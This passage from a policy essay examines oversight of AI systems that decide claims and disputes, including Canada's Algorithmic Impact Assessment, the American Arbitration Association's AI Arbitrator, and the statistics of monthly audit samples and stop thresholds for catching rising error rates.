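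Two scoring rules can make a system look safer than it is. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk lowers the total. And if the precautions earn at least 80% of their maximum score, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, would normally be at Level III. If its precautions earned 62 points, its risk score would drop to about 81 points, or 48%, which would put it at Level II, where it could decide alone. The deduction is reasonable if the precautions work, but most of the questions are about whether a precaution exists, not whether it works.

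Departments must publish their final answers to the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, for example, includes the immigration department's assessment of a system for study permit extensions. The questionnaire is also open source, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, so an outsider can change a doubtful answer and see whether the level changes.

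Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether the answers are correct. Employment and Social Development Canada writes that its model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". That could mean the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, or that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" really are unchanged. Under the second reading, about 10,000 of every 100,000 claims closed would be closed wrongly, including some where the person was owed more money. The department says staff check random "no change" cases by hand, but the assessment doesn't give the number checked or the results.

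The directive covers administrative decisions, not private disputes. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, it isn't legally binding, although a court could consider a breach when judging whether a decision was reasonable. It is still a useful model for publishing the reasoning behind a boundary, including the parts that look weak.

### What the American Arbitration Association promises

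The American Arbitration Association has committed itself to several of the same stages for its AI Arbitrator. In *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides prepared for UNCITRAL, it promises to test the system against completed cases before launch and to keep reviewing the changes that human arbitrators make. The association sets "human parity – not theoretical perfection" as its benchmark and claims the power to "slow, intervene, or pause expansion".

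The slides give no figure for how often arbitrators err or disagree, so outsiders can't tell what parity would mean. They also give no error rate at which the association would pause expansion, and a pause would leave existing users with the system that caused concern.

Human edits are an ambiguous measure of draft quality. If arbitrators change 20% of the drafts in January and 5% in June, the drafts may have improved or the arbitrators may be checking less carefully. The association could find out by having other arbitrators decide some of the cases without seeing the drafts. It had only one case on its docket in February 2026, so there was little to review at that point.

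Outsiders can read the American Arbitration Association's rules, compare editions, and see which disputes it accepts. Its product page mentions an AI Governance Committee, but the association publishes no accuracy figures. Canada publishes a self-reported figure that outsiders can't verify. Neither gives outsiders the files they would need to measure an error rate.

In Law360 (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler defend the association's narrow start. They say one challenge in expanding to other fields is finding similar collections of past cases. They would justify expansion by showing that cases are faster and cheaper and that users are comfortable with the quality and fairness. Users' comfort is weaker evidence than an error rate, because a party can be comfortable with a wrong award in its favour.

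### Two hundred cases a month

Once the system decides without prior approval, the marketplace needs a regular audit. Suppose that each month it draws 200 of the system's decided claims at random and has people decide them again without seeing the system's answers. If the true error rate is 3%, the audit will find six errors in an average month, but by chance it will sometimes find three or ten. The number of errors that triggers a stop needs to be high enough that chance alone rarely reaches it, but low enough to catch a real rise in the error rate.

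| Stop at | False alarm in a month, error rate still 3% | Caught in the first month, rate now 4% | Caught in the first month, rate now 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors | 8% | 28% | 77% |
| 12 errors | 2% | 11% | 54% |
| 14 errors | 0.3% | 3% | 32% |

With a limit of 12, the audit detects a doubling of the error rate within two months 79% of the time. False alarms occur in 2% of months, so the chance of at least one in a year is about one in five. Someone should therefore plan for people to take over after an alarm, check another sample, and restart the system if the first result was due to chance.

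The monthly limit is poor at catching a slow rise to 4%, so the marketplace should also watch the yearly total. In 2,400 audited claims, it would expect 72 errors at a 3% rate and 96 at 4%. A yearly limit of 90 would give a false alarm in about 2% of years at 3% and catch the rise in about 75% of years at 4%.

These calculations count only confirmed errors, because some disagreements between the auditors and the machine will be the auditors' own mistakes. If the auditors get 5% of claims wrong and the machine independently gets 3% wrong, they will disagree on about 15 claims in every 200. Counting all of those as machine errors would stop a sound system in most months, so a second person has to settle the disagreements. Some errors will still go undetected because the auditor and the machine make the same mistake.

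The file may also lack evidence, such as the neighbour's video. For a few of the 200 claims, say 20, the auditor should contact both sides and ask what is missing.

At the earlier illustrative cost of £80 a case, having people decide a sample of 200 claims again costs £16,000 a month, before any second opinions. This cost is nearly the same whether the system decides 1,000 claims a month or 100,000, because the audit's precision depends mainly on the sample size. Auditing therefore costs less per claim in large categories. In a category with only 200 claims a month, the marketplace would be paying people to decide every claim. A rise in the error rate also does more damage in a large category before anyone notices. Among 100,000 claims a month, a doubling from 3% to 6% adds 3,000 errors a month, so a marketplace of that size should sample weekly.

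### Smaller groups and new models

Small groups need their own audit samples. If 5% of buyers write in poor English, a 24% error rate on their claims adds only about two errors to the monthly count. A separate sample of 50 such claims would contain about 12 errors, compared with the one or two expected at a 3% rate.

Ten such checks, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of months. If a check raises an alarm about one group, the marketplace should therefore take a second sample from that group before shutting the whole system down.

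A new model or a change in the instructions should be tested before it is used on live claims. The old and new versions can decide the same 1,000 past claims. Suppose they disagree on 40, and people who study those 40 find the new version right in 28 and the old one right in 12. The new version makes 16 fewer errors, and the check costs £3,200 instead of the £80,000 needed for people to decide all 1,000 again. Reviewing only the disagreements is enough to compare the versions because each claim has only two possible outcomes, so when the versions disagree, one must be right.

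Somebody should still read the 12 claims that the new version got wrong. If ten of them involve deliveries to lockers, the update has created a new fault even though the total improved. The new version should then run on current claims for a while without its decisions taking effect, since the old claims may not resemble them.

The marketplace can do this only if it knows that the model has changed, so its contract should prevent the supplier from replacing the model without notice. The Government of Canada draft requires departments to keep every released version of the software, and the benefits model's audit trail records which version supported each decision. With such records, an institution that finds a fault can trace everyone the fault affected.

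### How a safe category becomes unsafe

A system can start making errors when the law changes. When the EU's new definition of a flight's arrival takes effect, a program that still counts the opening of the door as arrival will misjudge some delays close to three hours. Auditors will miss these errors if they also use the old definition, so somebody has to monitor the law and suspend affected claims on the day a change takes effect.

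Parties also learn which arguments win, because the association's Resolution Simulator runs on the AI Arbitrator and lets a law firm rehearse on the system that may later draft the award. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of turning a losing submission into a winning one, a firm that tried ten versions would have a 65% chance of finding one that works. Such a tool also helps honest parties drop hopeless claims. But a homeowner who writes only one version doesn't get this advantage, and a test on old cases would contain no submissions tuned in this way.

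The American Arbitration Association notes that parties already use AI to simulate outcomes and warns that restricting only arbitrators would create an imbalance. There is also an imbalance between the parties, so an institution could limit the number of simulations and check whether frequent users win more often than similar parties who don't use the tool.

Making claims easier to file changes the mix of claims as well as their number. Suppose the system wrongly pays 10% of bad claims and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones. If one claim in ten is bad, its overall error rate is 2.8%. If a chatbot makes filing so easy that four in ten are bad, the overall rate rises to 5.2%, even though the system's error rate on each kind of claim is the same. The extra claims also leave human reviewers less time for each case, just when the system needs closer checking.

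The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to update an assessment whenever a system's functions or scope change, and suggests more frequent reviews where volumes are high or the surroundings change quickly. But reviewing the assessment questionnaire won't by itself reveal a rising error rate, so the department also needs to check a fresh sample of decisions.

### Who should set the limits?

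The operator's staff usually know the disputes best, but the operator also gains from a wide scope. In the earlier illustration, each case moved from a person to the machine saved £78, while the parties bore the cost of any extra mistakes. A private provider that charges per case also gains by admitting more of them.

Canada's process contains the same conflict. An analyst in the branch that uses the benefits model completed the model's assessment and recorded "No trade-offs" between the interests of claimants and those of the programme. Under the 2024 draft of the directive, the senior official responsible for a programme would approve its systems at Levels I and II, where a system may decide alone.

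Repeat players have their own reasons to want AI to decide disputes. A landlord with 500 complaints a year can use predictable decisions to budget for compensation and learn which repairs it can safely postpone, while a tenant with one complaint gains much less from predictability. In Law360, Bates and Torres-Fowler expect repeat players to run controlled trials of AI arbitration, measure its speed, cost and quality, and use it more if it performs well. That is sensible, but a company may judge a process partly by whether it wins. If it can choose AI case by case, it will send the disputes that AI tends to decide in its favour. Requiring the company to accept AI for the whole category of disputes, or not at all, would remove that choice.

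Outside auditors can reduce the operator's influence if they draw their own samples and publish the results. They need access to private files and enough money to decide cases again. An auditor chosen and paid by the operator has a reason to please it, so a regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the operator. The 2023 Canadian directive requires at least one qualified expert to review a system from Level II upwards, and two at Level IV. The department must publish the review or a summary. But the expert may work for the government, and the review takes place before launch, so it can't examine live decisions.

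The public can also have a say. Canada's Federal Court will not use AI to make its judgments and orders until it has held a public consultation, Mondaq reports. A consultation can reveal harms that the operator overlooked, such as a form that blind tenants can't complete, but it can't measure accuracy.

Publishing decisions would let researchers and tenants' groups look for patterns that no single party can see. Someone would have to remove names and private details, which is difficult when a complaint describes a child's illness. Publication would also give large companies more material for learning what wins. An institution could limit both problems by publishing monthly error counts for each type of party and a small random sample of anonymised decisions.

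With an expiry date, the operator must show its results to keep using the system. A scheduled review is weaker because the system can keep running while the review is late. An annual expiry date would have forced officials several times to defend Robodebt's income averaging.

Expiry works only if people can take the cases back. If 8,000 claims a month suddenly return to an office with staff for 2,000, the operator can argue that renewal is the only option. The institution should start the renewal months early and keep enough trained staff to take over. The monthly audit also helps, because deciding 200 ordinary claims again keeps people in practice.
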